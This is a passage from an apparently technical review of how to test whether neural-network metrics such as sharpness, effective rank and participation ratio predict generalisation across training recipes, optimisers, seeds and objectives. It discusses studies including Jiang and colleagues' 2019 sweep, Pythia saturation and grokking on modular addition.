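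So a study needs both correlations, and a pool of networks in which either one could fail. Networks that share a recipe should differ noticeably in the target behaviour, because otherwise there is nothing to rank. Some recipes should also change the metric without changing the behaviour, as weight decay did for the Fisher–Rao norm in Mason-Williams and colleagues' experiments. If every recipe that raises the metric also raises accuracy, no score can separate the two effects.

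A pooled correlation can also be split into between-family and within-family parts. *Auditing Metrics for Synthetic Data Utility* (2026) did this for a score meant to predict how useful synthetic training data will be, using 21 datasets from seven families. The pooled correlation was 0.83. The correlation across the seven family averages was 0.89, but it fell to 0.52 after subtracting each family's average from its members. The score still ranked datasets within a family, though much less well than it ranked the full pool.

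Reversals like the one in pool 1 occur in practice. Martin and Mahoney (2021), in *Post-mortem on a deep learning contest*, examined about 150 image classifiers from a competition to predict generalisation. They grouped the networks by depth. Within each group, the networks differed only in training settings such as batch size, dropout and weight decay, and in some cases layer width. One metric was the logarithm of the largest eigenvalue of each layer's weight correlation matrix, averaged over layers. Among the 54 networks trained on photographs of house numbers, this metric rose with test accuracy within every depth group but fell with test accuracy across the whole set. A second metric, the exponent of a power law fitted to the eigenvalues, showed the opposite pattern. Neither metric reversed among the 96 networks trained on CIFAR-10, so a researcher who tested only those networks would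 not have seen the problem.

### Changing one setting at a time

Systematic testing of this kind began with Jiang and colleagues in 2019. They chose seven settings, gave each three values, and trained a small convolutional network on CIFAR-10 with all 3⁷ = 2,187 combinations. They repeated this five times and added a run on images of house numbers, for a total of more than 10,000 networks. For each network, they computed more than 40 measures, including sharpness, and compared them with the generalisation gap (test error minus training error).

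They stopped each run when its training loss reached 0.01 rather than after a fixed number of steps. With a fixed number, some networks would have fitted their training data more closely than others, and the training loss alone would have predicted much of the generalisation gap. They left out data augmentation for a similar reason. Augmented networks fit less completely and generalise better, so any measure that tracks the training loss would have seemed to predict generalisation well. Their results therefore don't cover augmentation, one of the most common changes to a training recipe.

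To score a measure on, say, learning rate, they took three networks that differed only in learning rate and computed Kendall's coefficient between the measure and the gap. They repeated this for every combination of the other six settings and averaged the results to get ψ for learning rate. The overall score is the average over the seven settings:

$$\Psi=\frac17\sum_{i=1}^{7}\psi_i$$

Depth and width belong to the architecture, so for questions about recipes it makes more sense to average over the other five. The last two columns of this table do that, using the published score for each setting:

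| Measure | Pooled τ | Ψ | Average over five recipe settings | Lowest of the five |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sharpness, scaled to the weights | 0.48 | 0.52 | 0.50 | 0.15 (dropout) |
| Sharpness bound, unscaled | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.36 | −0.36 (dropout) |
| Path norm | 0.37 | 0.31 | 0.21 | 0.05 (learning rate) |
| Variance of gradients after training | 0.31 | 0.29 | 0.34 | 0.12 (dropout) |
| Training loss | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.11 | −0.40 (dropout) |
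| Spectral bound | −0.54 | −0.43 | −0.38 | −0.76 (dropout) |

The path norm, which sums products of squared weights along every route from input to output, scored 0.93 on depth, and this accounts for much of its Ψ. The spectral bound, built from the largest singular value of each layer, ranked networks the wrong way round on all seven settings. Even the small differences in training loss left after the stopping rule had some predictive value.

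Jiang and colleagues also wanted to know whether a measure carried information about the gap that the settings did not. For each pair of networks, let V_μ record which has the higher measure and V_g which has the larger gap. They computed how much V_μ reveals about V_g once one already knows the values of some settings S for both networks, as a share of the uncertainty left in V_g. They then took the least favourable choice of up to two settings:

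$$\mathcal K(\mu)=\min_{|S|\le 2}\frac{I(V_\mu;V_g\mid U_S)}{H(V_g\mid U_S)}$$

Here I is mutual information, H is entropy and U_S is the known settings. A score of 0 means that two settings fully explain the measure's link to the gap. The number of weights scored 0, the spectral bound 0.036 and weight-scaled sharpness 0.054. For comparison, the true gap plus random noise of 5 percentage points scored 0.050. The spectral bound scored fairly well despite its negative correlations because mutual information ignores the direction of a relationship.

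This test is weak because it fixes at most two of the seven settings. *In Search of Robust Measures of Generalization*, by Dziugaite, Drouin and colleagues, pointed out that any of the other five could still affect both the measure and the gap. Fixing all seven would give every measure a score of zero, because there would be no variation left to explain. A positive score is therefore weak evidence that a measure affects generalisation.

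### The worst case instead of the average

Dziugaite and colleagues objected more strongly to averaging. In the table above, the unscaled sharpness bound has a respectable Ψ of 0.40, but it ranked networks wrongly more often than correctly when dropout changed, which would matter to someone about to tune dropout.

Their alternative is to score each comparison separately. An *environment* is a pair of complete training settings that differ in exactly one respect, such as a depth of three blocks against four with everything else equal. They trained ten networks with different random seeds at each setting, which gives 100 pairs per environment. With G and G′ for the generalisation errors of the two networks in a pair, and C and C′ for their values on the measure, the *sign-error* in environment e is

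$$\mathrm{SE}(e)=\tfrac12\,\mathbb E\big[1-\operatorname{sgn}(G'-G)\,\operatorname{sgn}(C'-C)\big]$$

If there are no ties, the sign-error is the share of pairs that the measure puts in the wrong order. It is 0 for a perfect measure and 0.5 for a coin flip. A measure that is always right in nine environments and always wrong in the tenth has an average sign-error of 0.1 but a worst-case sign-error of 1. Dziugaite and colleagues judged measures by the worst case.

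One study trained 10,000 networks, varying the learning rate, depth, width, training-set size and dataset, and tested 24 measures. Every measure had a worst-case sign-error of 1, meaning it was wrong every time in at least one environment.

Most measures correctly predicted the effect of more training data, and measures based on the size of the weights did best when the learning rate changed. No measure reliably predicted the effect of depth. One flatness measure worked well between three and four blocks but failed completely between four and five, with almost all of the failures on CIFAR-10. On the house-number dataset alone, the path norm made no errors when depth changed.

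Chance can produce false failures too. If two settings give nearly the same test error, their measured order is random, and even a perfect metric will be wrong half the time. Dziugaite and colleagues dropped pairs whose difference was too small to measure reliably with the test set. With 10,000 test images, they required a difference of about 2 percentage points. Width hardly affected the error, so only 328 of 4,000 width environments remained. Jiang and colleagues did not filter pairs this way, so some of their low scores for width may be noise.

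The worst case is a harsh standard, and it gets harsher with every environment added, since one failure is enough to give a bad score. A sensible report includes the average, the 90th percentile and the worst case, along with the change of recipe that caused the worst case, because a metric that fails only when depth changes is still usable for someone who never changes depth.

*Generalization Measures under Controlled Covariate Shift* (Nakai, Fadhloun and colleagues, 2026) applied both scores to three small image architectures tested on corrupted and perturbed versions of the CIFAR-10 test images. For one architecture, many measures did no better than chance on corrupted images when the learning rate changed, but more measures did well when weight decay changed. In Jiang and colleagues' study, weight-scaled sharpness had done about equally well on both settings, at 0.76 and 0.74. Results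 for a setting on ordinary test images may therefore not hold on degraded ones.

### Cheap baselines

Even when networks differ in only one training setting, that setting can still affect both the metric and the behaviour. A metric should therefore also predict behaviour better than the training recipe alone does.

Jiang and colleagues published the numbers for such a comparison. They scored familiar rules of thumb, such as that more dropout or a higher learning rate gives a smaller gap. Each comparison changes only one setting, so the rules can be combined into one predictor that doesn't use the trained network. In this pool, its average over the five recipe settings is 0.61, against 0.50 for weight-scaled sharpness, the best measure in the main results. Sharpness was better only at comparing optimisers (0.30 against −0.06) and, slightly, on learning rate and weight decay. The rules come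 from years of experience with similar networks, so they would be less help with an unfamiliar recipe.

With a larger pool, a researcher can fit a regression that gives each recipe its own baseline and see how much the metric adds. *How to train your model organism* did this with 80 language models trained to follow decision trees of different depths. It tested whether four metrics used to validate the models predicted how well an AI agent with an interpretability tool could recover the rule. After controlling for tree depth, the metrics predicted the agent's success with six of nine tools, but they explained only another 6 to 9 percentage points of the variance.

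Loss or accuracy on held-out data from the training distribution is another baseline, and often a strong one. Nakai and colleagues used each measure to choose one network from each of 26 candidate sets, and recorded where the chosen network fell between the best available (0) and the worst (1). The average was 0.13 for weight-scaled sharpness measured relative to the starting weights, 0.18 for accuracy on clean validation images and 0.39 for random choice. The intervals for sharpness and validation accuracy overlap considerably (0.08–0.19 and 0.11–0.26), and are probably too narrow because some of the sets share training runs.

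That experiment rewarded a small gap between training accuracy and accuracy on altered images, which even a network that has learned almost nothing can have. Nagarsekar, Bhat and colleagues (2026), in *A Generalisation Signal Need Not Be a Model-Selection Signal*, found a similar problem when choosing among 48 networks for each of several biology tasks. On one protein task, their activation-based metric picked a network with lower test error than validation loss did in all 20 repetitions. But in the typical pick, 99.8% of the units were dead, and the network gave almost the same output for every protein. Predicting the training average happened to be close to optimal under that shift in the data. Once they excluded collapsed networks, the metric's advantage was no longer statistically significant. On another protein task, choosing networks by parameter count worked better than choosing by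 validation loss.

These cases argue for using performance itself as the target behaviour where possible, and for looking at the networks a metric selects.

### Holding out whole recipes

Researchers who fit anything to the pool, such as a threshold, a layer to measure or a combination of metrics, usually test it on networks left out of the fitting. Leaving out single networks is not enough to support a claim about transfer. In pool 2, for example, a rule could predict the average accuracy of the other B networks when the metric is above 4.5, and that of the other A networks otherwise. When one network is left out at a time, the rule's predictions are never more than 2 points off, even though it only distinguishes the two recipes. When all the B networks are left out, the rule can only predict A's average of 71.5%, which is 8.5 to 11.5 points too low for them.

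*Richness Is Not Evenness* (2026) is a good example of testing a metric on models that weren't used to build it. It studied language models trained repeatedly on their own output and tested a detector on 660 measurements from three model families. Each test held out one family entirely, including all its settings and seeds, and used only the other two to choose the features, their scaling and whether a high or low value counted as a warning. Averaged over the families, the detector ranked a random positive case above a random negative one 93.5% of the time. That is a good result, but counting the rounds of self-training reached 85.5%, and three families is a small sample.

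The same discipline applies to choices that don't look like fitting, such as the order α in Rényi sharpness, the size of a perturbation, and the direction a metric is expected to point. It also helps to state in advance what would count as transfer. *Rules of Thumb for Decision Models* (2026) fixed its tests before each run, and in one of them a rule counted as transferring only if it held on at least five of seven other models and clearly reversed on none.

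### Counting recipes, not networks

If a pool of 200 networks comes from four training recipes, all 200 provide evidence about how well the metric ranks networks within a recipe, but the sample size for ranking across recipes is only four. Treating the 200 networks as independent makes the uncertainty about ranking across recipes look far too small.

The standard remedy is a *cluster bootstrap*. An ordinary bootstrap draws networks at random from the pool, with replacement, recomputes the correlation, and repeats this many times to see how much it varies. A cluster bootstrap does the same with recipes, keeping all the networks from each recipe together. In pool 2, half the draws contain both A and B and give 0.76, while the other half contain one recipe twice and give 0. The strong pooled correlation therefore depends on having exactly these two recipes. *Post-Training Recipe, More Than Model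 Family, Shapes Multi-Agent LLM Conversational Behavior* (2026) studied conversations between pairs of language models and used a version that also resamples within each drawn group. The resulting intervals were about 1.5 times as wide as those from an ordinary bootstrap.

Cluster methods become unreliable when there are few clusters or when their sizes differ greatly. *Rules of Thumb for Decision Models* measured the false alarm rates of several methods on grouped test items, with a nominal rate of 5%. Treating items as independent produced false alarms 38 to 46% of the time, and a cluster bootstrap produced them 8.5 to 8.8% of the time. Only a *wild cluster bootstrap*, which keeps all the clusters but multiplies each one's errors by a random factor, stayed near 5%.

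No method can make up for having very few recipes. Across two recipes, the correlation between average metric and average behaviour is always +1 or −1. Across four, even if the metric is useless, ranking the recipes by average metric gives exactly the same order as ranking them by average behaviour, or exactly the reverse, one time in 12 by chance. With five, this happens one time in 60. On a fixed budget, a researcher interested in transfer should usually use more recipes and train fewer networks with each.

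Fine-tuned versions of the same pretrained model share most of their training, so they count as one recipe and belong in one cluster, even if their last stage of training differed.

### Random seeds

Two networks trained with the same recipe but different random seeds will have somewhat different metric values and behaviour. If a change of recipe moves the metric no more than a change of seed does, its effect can't be distinguished from this noise.

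Seed noise also pulls correlations towards zero, so a good metric can seem to fail. Li and Ni (2026), in *Measured or Real?*, describe this with *reliability*, the share of the variation in a score that would reappear with new seeds. If a score from one seed has reliability r, the average over K seeds has reliability

$$r_K=\frac{K r}{1+(K-1)r}$$

The expected observed correlation is roughly the true correlation times the square root of the product of the two reliabilities. Suppose the true correlation between metric and behaviour is 0.8, and each has a reliability of 0.5 with one seed per recipe. The observed correlation will then be about 0.4. Averaging over four seeds raises each reliability to 0.8 and the observed correlation to about 0.64.

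Dividing the observed correlation by the estimated noise factor avoids the extra training but can give impossible results. Li and Ni tried this on two scores of how hard training images are, with two seeds each, and got correlations above 1 in size for 70 of 100 image classes. Some of the estimated reliabilities were close to zero, and dividing by them greatly inflated the correlations. They also found that two scores from the same run share that run's noise, which inflates the correlation between them. They recommend computing the two scores on different seeds.

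That advice suits claims about recipes, where the question is whether recipes with a higher average metric behave better on average, but not claims about individual networks. If a metric is meant to identify the best of ten runs that differ only in seed, it has to predict the differences between those runs, and averaging over seeds would remove the test. Sharpness failed this test on the 50 BERT models.

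Seeds also make it possible to measure instability directly. Zhang and Louis (2025) argue in *Position* that many generalisation measures are fragile. They propose calculating how much a measure varies among networks with nearly the same test error, then subtracting the variation due to seeds. The rest comes from hyperparameters that changed the measure with little effect on test error. Path norms and several measures based on the distance or size of weights had high instability. Parameter counts had almost none, but only because training can't change them, so low instability isn't evidence that a metric predicts anything.

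### Testing many metrics at once

Testing 40 useless metrics at the usual 5% level will produce two "significant" results on average. Holm's correction sorts the p-values from smallest to largest and requires the smallest to be below 0.05/40, the next below 0.05/39, and so on. The first p-value that misses its threshold counts as not significant, and so do all those after it. This keeps the chance of even one false finding to at most 5%. The Benjamini–Hochberg correction is more lenient and limits the expected share of false findings among those reported, which suits a first screening.

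The choice of correction for multiple comparisons can change the conclusion. *ProactBench* (2026) computed 36 correlations between benchmark scores across 16 language models. For one of its new scores, three of six correlations with established benchmarks were significant both without correction and after Benjamini–Hochberg correction, but none were significant after Holm correction.

The correction also increases the number of recipes a study needs. If a study tests 40 metrics, the best one needs a p-value of 0.00125 or lower. A metric that orders six recipes perfectly has a two-sided p-value of 2/720, or 0.0028, which is too high. The study therefore needs at least seven recipes, and more if the metric orders them imperfectly. The count of metrics should include every variant tried, so a metric computed at ten layers counts as ten.

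## Varying the optimiser and hyperparameters

The mildest change to training alters only the optimiser or its settings, keeping the objective and data the same. The most detailed test of such a change in language models concerns the effective rank of the *unembedding matrix*, the final layer that turns a hidden state into a score for each possible next word.

### Late-training saturation in Pythia

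The belief that a low effective rank harms performance comes from work on the Pythia models, which were released with checkpoints from throughout training. Godey and colleagues found that in the models with up to 410 million parameters, the loss began to rise again late in training, an effect known as *saturation*. The 160-million-parameter model answered 79.6% of a set of science questions correctly at its best checkpoint but only 73.4% at its last. Over the same period, the singular values of the small models' unembedding matrices became increasingly equal, until the largest suddenly diverged from the rest. Godey and colleagues measured how far the singular values' shares of their total were from uniform. This measure is the logarithm of the ratio of the matrix's width to its effective rank, so it carries the same information as the effective rank.

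Their explanation is that if hidden states consist of d numbers, the table of a model's word scores over all contexts has a rank of at most d, while real text seems to need a much higher rank. To see how much this matters, they froze several pretrained models and trained new output layers of limited rank on top. Performance got worse once the rank fell below about 1,000, regardless of model size.

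However, that experiment limited the ordinary rank. A matrix with a very low effective rank can still have full ordinary rank, which lets the model use every direction. The experiment helps explain why narrow models do worse than wide ones, but it doesn't show that models with uneven singular values should do worse than others of the same width. Comparing the Pythia models couldn't settle that question, because they were trained in mostly the same way.

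### 108 models, one setting at a time

Kulkarni and colleagues therefore trained their own models, following the design of OLMo, another open family of language models. They used six sizes, from 4 to 75 million parameters excluding embeddings, with widths from 64 to 768. All the models had six layers, used the AdamW optimiser and were trained on the Pile, the text collection behind Pythia. The base recipe used 8 billion tokens (word pieces), batches of 32 sequences, a weight decay of 0.1, a learning rate suited to the model's size, and a schedule that lowered this rate to 1% of its peak by the end. They mostly changed one setting at a time. This gave 18 models per size, but only 14 distinct recipes, because the base recipe appears in all five groups of settings.

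| Change | Effective rank | Loss on the training distribution |
|---|---|---|
| Larger batch (32 to 512 sequences) | Rose, most in small models | Fell, then rose again |
| Stronger weight decay (0.01 to 0.5) | Rose | Lowest at weak decay in the 4M and 8M models, at moderate decay in larger ones |
| Higher learning rate | Changed little | Fell in small models, rose in large ones |
| Higher final learning rate (0, 1% or 10% of the peak) | Highest at 10% | Rose |
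| More tokens (8 to 128 billion), with larger batches | Rose | Fell |

Whether a higher rank goes with a lower or a higher loss depends on which setting changes. Training on more tokens raised the rank and lowered the loss, as the Pythia findings would suggest, but a higher final learning rate increased both.

Batch size had one of the largest effects on rank. Kulkarni and colleagues suggest that in small batches, common words dominate the updates and push the rows of the matrix in similar directions. Large batches average over more words, which weakens this effect.

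The number of updates probably matters too. The unembedding matrix has 50,304 rows and at most 768 columns. If its initial entries are independent random numbers, then in theory all its singular values lie within about 12% of a common value, so its effective rank starts close to the maximum. With 8 billion tokens, a model takes about 122,000 updates at a batch size of 32 but only about 7,600 at 512. A high rank may therefore partly mean that training has not moved the matrix far from its initial values. Kulkarni and colleagues make a similar comparison with randomly initialised models to explain why very large batches can leave a matrix with a high rank and little useful structure.

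The result for tokens is harder to interpret because the runs with more tokens also used larger batches, up to 512 sequences at 128 billion tokens, to limit the number of updates. Larger batches raise the rank on their own, so we can't tell from this experiment how much of the increase came from the extra tokens.

### Counterexamples and correlations

Effective rank did not always track loss. Among the 28M models with a loss near 5, it ranged from 40% to 80% of the width, and among the 4M models with a loss around 6.5, from 10% to 80%. Many of the poor models with high ranks had trained on 8 or 32 billion tokens with batch sizes of 256 or 512. Some 4M models with weak weight decay did well despite extremely low ranks. The worst models overall were those that combined a high learning rate with a final rate of 10%, not those with the lowest ranks.

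Across the whole pool, the Spearman correlation between effective rank and loss was still −0.70, but model size and the training settings affect both quantities. After controlling for all the hyperparameters, the correlation shrank to −0.13 in one analysis and −0.26 in another. Kulkarni and colleagues also predicted loss from model size, compute and token count. Adding effective rank as a predictor did not improve the predictions on models left out of the fitting.

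The choice of matrix also mattered. When effective rank was computed on the last hidden states instead of the unembedding matrix, its correlation with loss was +0.77, so a higher rank went with worse models. This correlation also nearly vanished (−0.12) after controlling for the hyperparameters. Isotropy, which measures how evenly the rows of the matrix point in all directions, correlated somewhat more strongly with loss under the same controls, at −0.28. It tracked loss closely when batch size changed, but not when weight decay changed. Loss on the training distribution predicted loss on unfamiliar text much better than any of these geometric metrics did, though it did not reliably predict performance after fine-tuning.

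### Pythia-14M and OLMo-14M

To examine saturation directly, Kulkarni and colleagues trained a 14M model, OLMo-14M, to match Pythia-14M's configuration. The only architectural difference was that OLMo-14M's layers applied attention and the feed-forward step in sequence, while Pythia's apply them in parallel. Pythia-14M's loss rose near the end of training, just as its effective rank dropped sharply. Neither happened in OLMo-14M, so training a small model for a long time does not always cause saturation.

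Those two models by themselves are consistent with low rank causing saturation, since the one that kept its rank also kept its performance. A third run, which trained OLMo-14M on 8 billion tokens with a batch size of 32, is stronger evidence against this. Its effective rank fell well below that of the first OLMo run, but its loss did not rise. The run used far less text than the Pythia models, which trained on 300 billion tokens, so it doesn't rule out harm from low rank later in training.

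The rank also fell gradually in the third run and abruptly in Pythia-14M, so a sudden drop might be a warning sign even if a low rank isn't. Kulkarni and colleagues suspect that parallel attention contributed to Pythia's trouble. They also note that the largest singular value was much higher in Pythia-14M than in their own models, but they did not test either explanation.

### Quantisation

Effective rank was more informative about *quantisation*, which rounds a trained model's weights to fewer bits to save memory. Among the 4M models, lower rank almost always came with higher loss after rounding. The 28M models followed the same pattern with a few outliers, and the 75M models followed it less consistently. The 4M models with weak weight decay, which had performed well before rounding despite very low ranks, performed much worse afterwards.

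A metric might fail on ordinary loss and succeed here because rounding acts on the weights. Rounding can degrade two networks that compute the same function by different amounts, so sensitivity to how the weights encode that function may be an advantage. But with the hyperparameters held constant, the correlation was only −0.21, and adding effective rank to the baseline predictors explained less than 1% more of the variance.

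### Matched settings and small models

Kulkarni and colleagues advise comparing effective rank only between models with matched training settings, and only alongside tests on real tasks. They also advise against stopping a run because its rank is falling, since some of their best models had fairly low ranks.

The largest model Kulkarni and colleagues trained is tiny by current standards, and their results may not extrapolate to larger ones. Within each size, the raw correlation between rank and loss was between −0.61 and −0.71. After controlling for the other settings, it was 0.02 for the 4M models, around −0.25 for the three sizes from 16M to 40M, and −0.48 for the 75M models. Kulkarni and colleagues point out that small models reach their best batch size sooner, so more of the small models trained with batches that were too large, which kept their ranks high while harming their performance.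 If this explains the weaker correlation in small models, the link could be stronger in models larger than those they tested.

The evidence for such a trend is weak. With 18 models, a correlation of −0.48 has a p-value of about 0.04 before accounting for the control variables, but the smallest of six p-values would have to be below 0.0083 to pass Holm's correction. It is still unclear whether effective rank is more informative about large models when their settings match.

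### Circuits for modular addition

Similar questions arise about *circuits*, the parts of a network that carry out a particular computation. A popular test case is modular addition, in which numbers wrap around as on a clock, so that 7 + 28 = 4 when counting modulo 31. Networks trained on part of the addition table often memorise it first and only much later begin to solve the remaining sums correctly, which researchers call *grokking*. Researchers understand the resulting algorithm well. The network represents each number as an angle at several frequencies and adds the angles.

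Sager, Vilimelis Aceituno and colleagues (2026), in *Grokking Can Be Steered*, asked how many neurons share this work. They used a ReLU network with two hidden layers of 256 neurons and measured the size aⱼ of the weights leading out of each neuron in the first. The *participation ratio* of these sizes is

$$\mathrm{PR}=\frac{\big(\sum_{j=1}^{n}a_j\big)^2}{n\sum_{j=1}^{n}a_j^2}$$

For four neurons with sizes (1, 1, 1, 1) the ratio is 1, and for (1, 1, 0, 0) it is 4/(4 × 2) = 0.5. In networks trained with Adam and the older form of weight decay, the ratio was about 0.60, equivalent to 154 equally used neurons out of 256, and about 84 neurons were nearly unused. With AdamW, which handles weight decay differently, the ratio was 0.91.

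#### How weight decay enters the optimiser

Adam keeps running averages of its input (m̂) and of the input's square (v̂), and divides the first by the square root of the second. This makes the step roughly independent of the size of the input. The older, *coupled* form of weight decay adds the decay term λw to the gradient g before this division, and AdamW applies it afterwards:

$$\text{Adam, coupled decay:}\quad \Delta w=-\eta\,\frac{\hat m}{\sqrt{\hat v}+\epsilon},\qquad \hat m,\hat v \text{ computed from } g+\lambda w$$

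$$\text{AdamW:}\quad \Delta w=-\eta\left[\frac{\hat m}{\sqrt{\hat v}+\epsilon}+\lambda w\right],\qquad \hat m,\hat v \text{ computed from } g$$

Here η is the learning rate and ε is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. Suppose two neurons each have a weight of 1, λ is 0.001, and increasing either weight would reduce the loss, with steady gradients of −0.1 for the first and −0.0001 for the second. With coupled decay, Adam's inputs are −0.099 and +0.0009. After the division, both steps are about the same size, so the first weight grows and the second shrinks at about the same rate. With AdamW and the same λ, both weights grow. Coupled decay therefore tends to remove neurons that receive weak gradients, even if they are useful.

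Sager and colleagues tested this explanation by rescaling the gradient, the decay term or both for each neuron in the first layer. They used the factor that would give every neuron a gradient of the same size.

| Gradient | Decay term | Participation ratio | Nearly unused neurons | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | Unchanged | 0.61 | 84 | 99.5% |
| Equalised | Unchanged | 0.99 | 0 | 97.6% |
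| Unchanged | Rescaled to give the same ratio to the gradient | 0.99 | 0 | 97.9% |
| Equalised | Multiplied by the same factor as the gradient | 0.57 | 92 | 99.6% |

The circuit spread out only when the ratio of gradient to decay changed. Equalising the gradients while keeping that ratio fixed left the circuit concentrated.

Every learning rule that led to grokking produced the same algorithm, according to several checks, including a fit of the network's scores to the expected trigonometric functions. The checks also ruled out a known alternative algorithm for the same task.

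The participation ratio ranged only from 0.53 to 0.63 across three learning rates and two strengths of coupled weight decay, and from 0.47 to 0.61 across seven other optimisers with coupled decay. Nero, which normalises the gradient of each neuron separately and was used without weight decay, gave 0.99. Anyone who had tried only the first two sets of settings might reasonably have concluded that modular addition needs a concentrated circuit.

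Rescaling a ReLU neuron can change the size of its outgoing weights without changing the network's output, so Sager and colleagues also multiplied each size by the neuron's average activation, which cancels the rescaling. By this measure, equalising the gradients still raised the ratio from 0.34 to 0.81. In the AdamW networks, the ratio averaged only 0.41 at the end of training, because a few dozen neurons were active on every input and only added a constant to the scores. Excluding those neurons and the constant part of the other neurons' activity raised the ratio to 0.88.

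#### What the concentration predicts

The concentrated and spread-out networks did almost equally well on the original task, but they responded differently to losing neurons and to learning a new task. Sager and colleagues could remove 62% of the neurons from a concentrated network, starting with those with the smallest outgoing weights, before test accuracy fell below 90%. In a spread-out network they could remove only 20%. When they deleted neurons at random, the spread-out network held up better. The concentrated network also learned subtraction in 640 epochs (passes through the training data), compared with 1,540 for the spread-out one and 1,410 for a new network. Much of its advantage came from the nearly unused neurons, which it could use for the new task.

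As with quantisation, the metric was informative about the effects of altering the network but provided little information about performance on the original task.

Most of these experiments used very small networks, but Sager and colleagues also studied a language model with 30 million parameters. With Adam and coupled weight decay, 24% of the units in its feed-forward layers were nearly unused, compared with 0.9% with AdamW. Someone who counts the neurons in a circuit therefore needs to know which form of weight decay the developers used before attributing the count to the task.

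### A sparsity signal at three strengths of weight decay

In *Grokking*, Zhang, Shen and colleagues (2026) tracked a different metric during training. They decomposed the embedding matrix of a transformer trained on modular arithmetic into frequencies and computed the Gini coefficient of the energy across them. The coefficient is 0 if the energy is spread evenly and approaches 1 if a few frequencies hold nearly all of it. It rose sharply around the time the network began to generalise. Shuffling the trained weights destroyed the signal, so it depended on how the weights were arranged and not just on their sizes.

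The sharp rise appeared with a weight decay of 0, 0.1 and 1, but stronger decay generally led to higher values, so a fixed threshold would not transfer across these settings. A cut-off based on networks with strong decay could miss a network that had learned the same structure with none. All the runs used AdamW, and the researchers acknowledge that a comparison with Adam and SGD (plain gradient descent on small batches) is missing. Sager and colleagues' results suggest that this gap matters, because in their experiments the form of weight decay had a much larger effect than its strength.

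Effective rank also fell as these networks began to generalise and their performance improved greatly, whereas in Pythia it fell as performance got worse. This difference isn't surprising, because modular addition can be solved with only a few frequencies, while predicting natural text needs many directions. Even the sign of the relation between effective rank and performance therefore has to be checked for each kind of task.

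### Do optimisers select different solutions?

These results could mean that the metrics mostly record irrelevant details of training. In *Optimizers Qualitatively Alter Solutions And We Should Leverage This*, Pascanu, Lyle and colleagues (2025) suggest another explanation, that different optimisers produce different kinds of solution. When a loss has a single minimum, the optimiser affects only how quickly training reaches it. A neural network's loss has many minima, and different optimisers reach different ones. The architecture determines which functions a network can express, and the optimiser helps determine which of those training can reach. Pascanu and colleagues argue that researchers judge optimisers too much by speed and not enough by the kind of solution they produce.

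Pascanu and colleagues' main example is forgetting. SGD and Adam treat each weight more or less separately. The optimiser Shampoo also accounts for how changing one weight affects the gradient of another. Pascanu and colleagues expected this to avoid wasted movement and so produce representations that occupy fewer dimensions, leaving more room for later tasks.

Researchers trained small networks on three versions of a handwritten-digit task in sequence, each with the pixels in a different order. For each of ten random seeds, all the optimisers started from the same weights, and each had its settings tuned separately. Networks trained with Shampoo had the highest final average accuracy over the three tasks, mainly because they forgot less. In the network whose features the researchers examined, Shampoo also produced a lower effective rank than SGD or AdamW. In a second experiment, networks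 learned the digits two at a time. The one trained with Adam did well only on the last pair, while the one trained with Shampoo kept some of its accuracy on earlier pairs. Lowering Adam's learning rate did not eliminate this difference.

If this is right, a metric that changes with the optimiser may reflect a real difference that ordinary test loss does not show. Kulkarni and colleagues' fine-tuning experiments offer a little support. After fine-tuning on code, models with higher effective ranks showed slightly more forgetting of the original text, and low-rank models with weak weight decay tended to do best on that text. But the differences were small, and with hyperparameters held constant, effective rank had no statistically significant relation to loss on the original text.

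The digit experiments are also limited evidence. Pascanu and colleagues describe their examples as closer to thought experiments than to a methodological contribution. Shampoo lowered both effective rank and forgetting, but the experiments do not show that the lower rank caused the reduction in forgetting. Also, not every metric changes much with the optimiser. When Sager and colleagues trained networks with Shampoo and Adam, both with coupled weight decay, the participation ratios were close, at 0.56 and 0.60 respectively.

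Pascanu and colleagues accept the objection that a suitable change of architecture could produce the same effects as a change of optimiser. They point out, however, that someone fine-tuning a large pretrained model can still choose the optimiser but can't change the architecture.

### Which layers a vision model depends on

Training can also change where in a network the important computation happens. In *How Do Training Methods Influence the Utilization of Vision Models?*, Gavrikov, Agnihotri and colleagues (2024) compared 50 image classifiers that all used the ResNet-50 architecture and the same ImageNet training images. They replaced the weights of one layer at a time with random values and measured how much the predicted probabilities changed, which they call the layer's *criticality*. Criticality is near 0% if the network barely needs the layer's learned weights and near 100% if its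 predictions change completely.

Earlier studies used simpler training recipes and found that randomising some layers had almost no effect. Gavrikov and colleagues found no layer for which this was true in all 50 models. One convolution in the third of the network's four stages averaged only 36% criticality, but reached 95% in a model trained with PixMix, a form of data augmentation. The first convolution and the final classification layer were critical in every model.

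These recipes differed in more than the optimiser and its settings. Some used other objectives, heavy augmentation or *adversarial training*, which trains a network on images altered to fool it. A group of modern supervised recipes comes closest to a change of hyperparameters, combining longer training with many adjusted settings. These recipes made the early layers more critical and the deeper ones less so. Adversarial training also made the early stages more critical, and average criticality rose with the strength of the attack used in training.

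Average criticality was a poor guide to accuracy. Over all 50 models, the Spearman correlation was −0.46, so networks that depended on more of their layers tended to be less accurate. Most of this correlation came from the adversarially trained models, and without them it was only −0.17. An earlier study had found the opposite, that networks with higher criticality generalised better, but it trained its networks without weight decay or batch normalisation, which are both standard in practice.

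## Varying the training objective

Changing the objective changes which features help to lower the loss, so a metric computed from those features may no longer measure the same thing. The best evidence comes from vision models, because public repositories hold many networks trained with and without labels.

In *supervised* training, every example comes with a label, such as the name of the object in a photograph, and the network learns to predict it. *Self-supervised* training uses no labels. Many methods make two altered copies of each picture, for example by cropping it and changing its colours, and train the network to give both copies similar features. The network could meet this objective alone by giving every picture the same features, a failure called *collapse*. Contrastive methods such as MoCo prevent collapse by pushing the features of different pictures apart, while Barlow Twins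 and VICReg penalise correlations between the coordinates of the features. Masked methods such as MAE avoid the problem by hiding parts of a picture and training the network to fill them in. CLIP, which usually counts as a separate family, matches pictures with their captions.

Supervised training needs no such safeguard, because a network that gave every picture the same features couldn't predict the labels. But it also does little to preserve differences between pictures with the same label. A network could even map each class to its own single point and still label every picture correctly. With the 1,000 ImageNet classes, its features would then span at most 1,000 directions, however wide the network was. Well-spread features may therefore be a sign that self-supervised training worked, but low spread in a supervised network may only mean that it discarded information the labels didn't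 require.

This difference shows up even when the architecture stays the same. *Probing Biological and Artificial Neural Networks with Task-dependent Neural Manifolds* (Kuoch, Chou et al., 2023) compares ten ResNet-50s trained on ImageNet, three with labels and seven without. Each network processed pictures of 64 objects from eight categories, and the paper examines the cloud of features that each category formed. In the later layers, the supervised networks' clouds had smaller radii and fewer dimensions, which made them easier to separate with a linear classifier. The self-supervised networks' clouds were larger, but their orientations were more alike.

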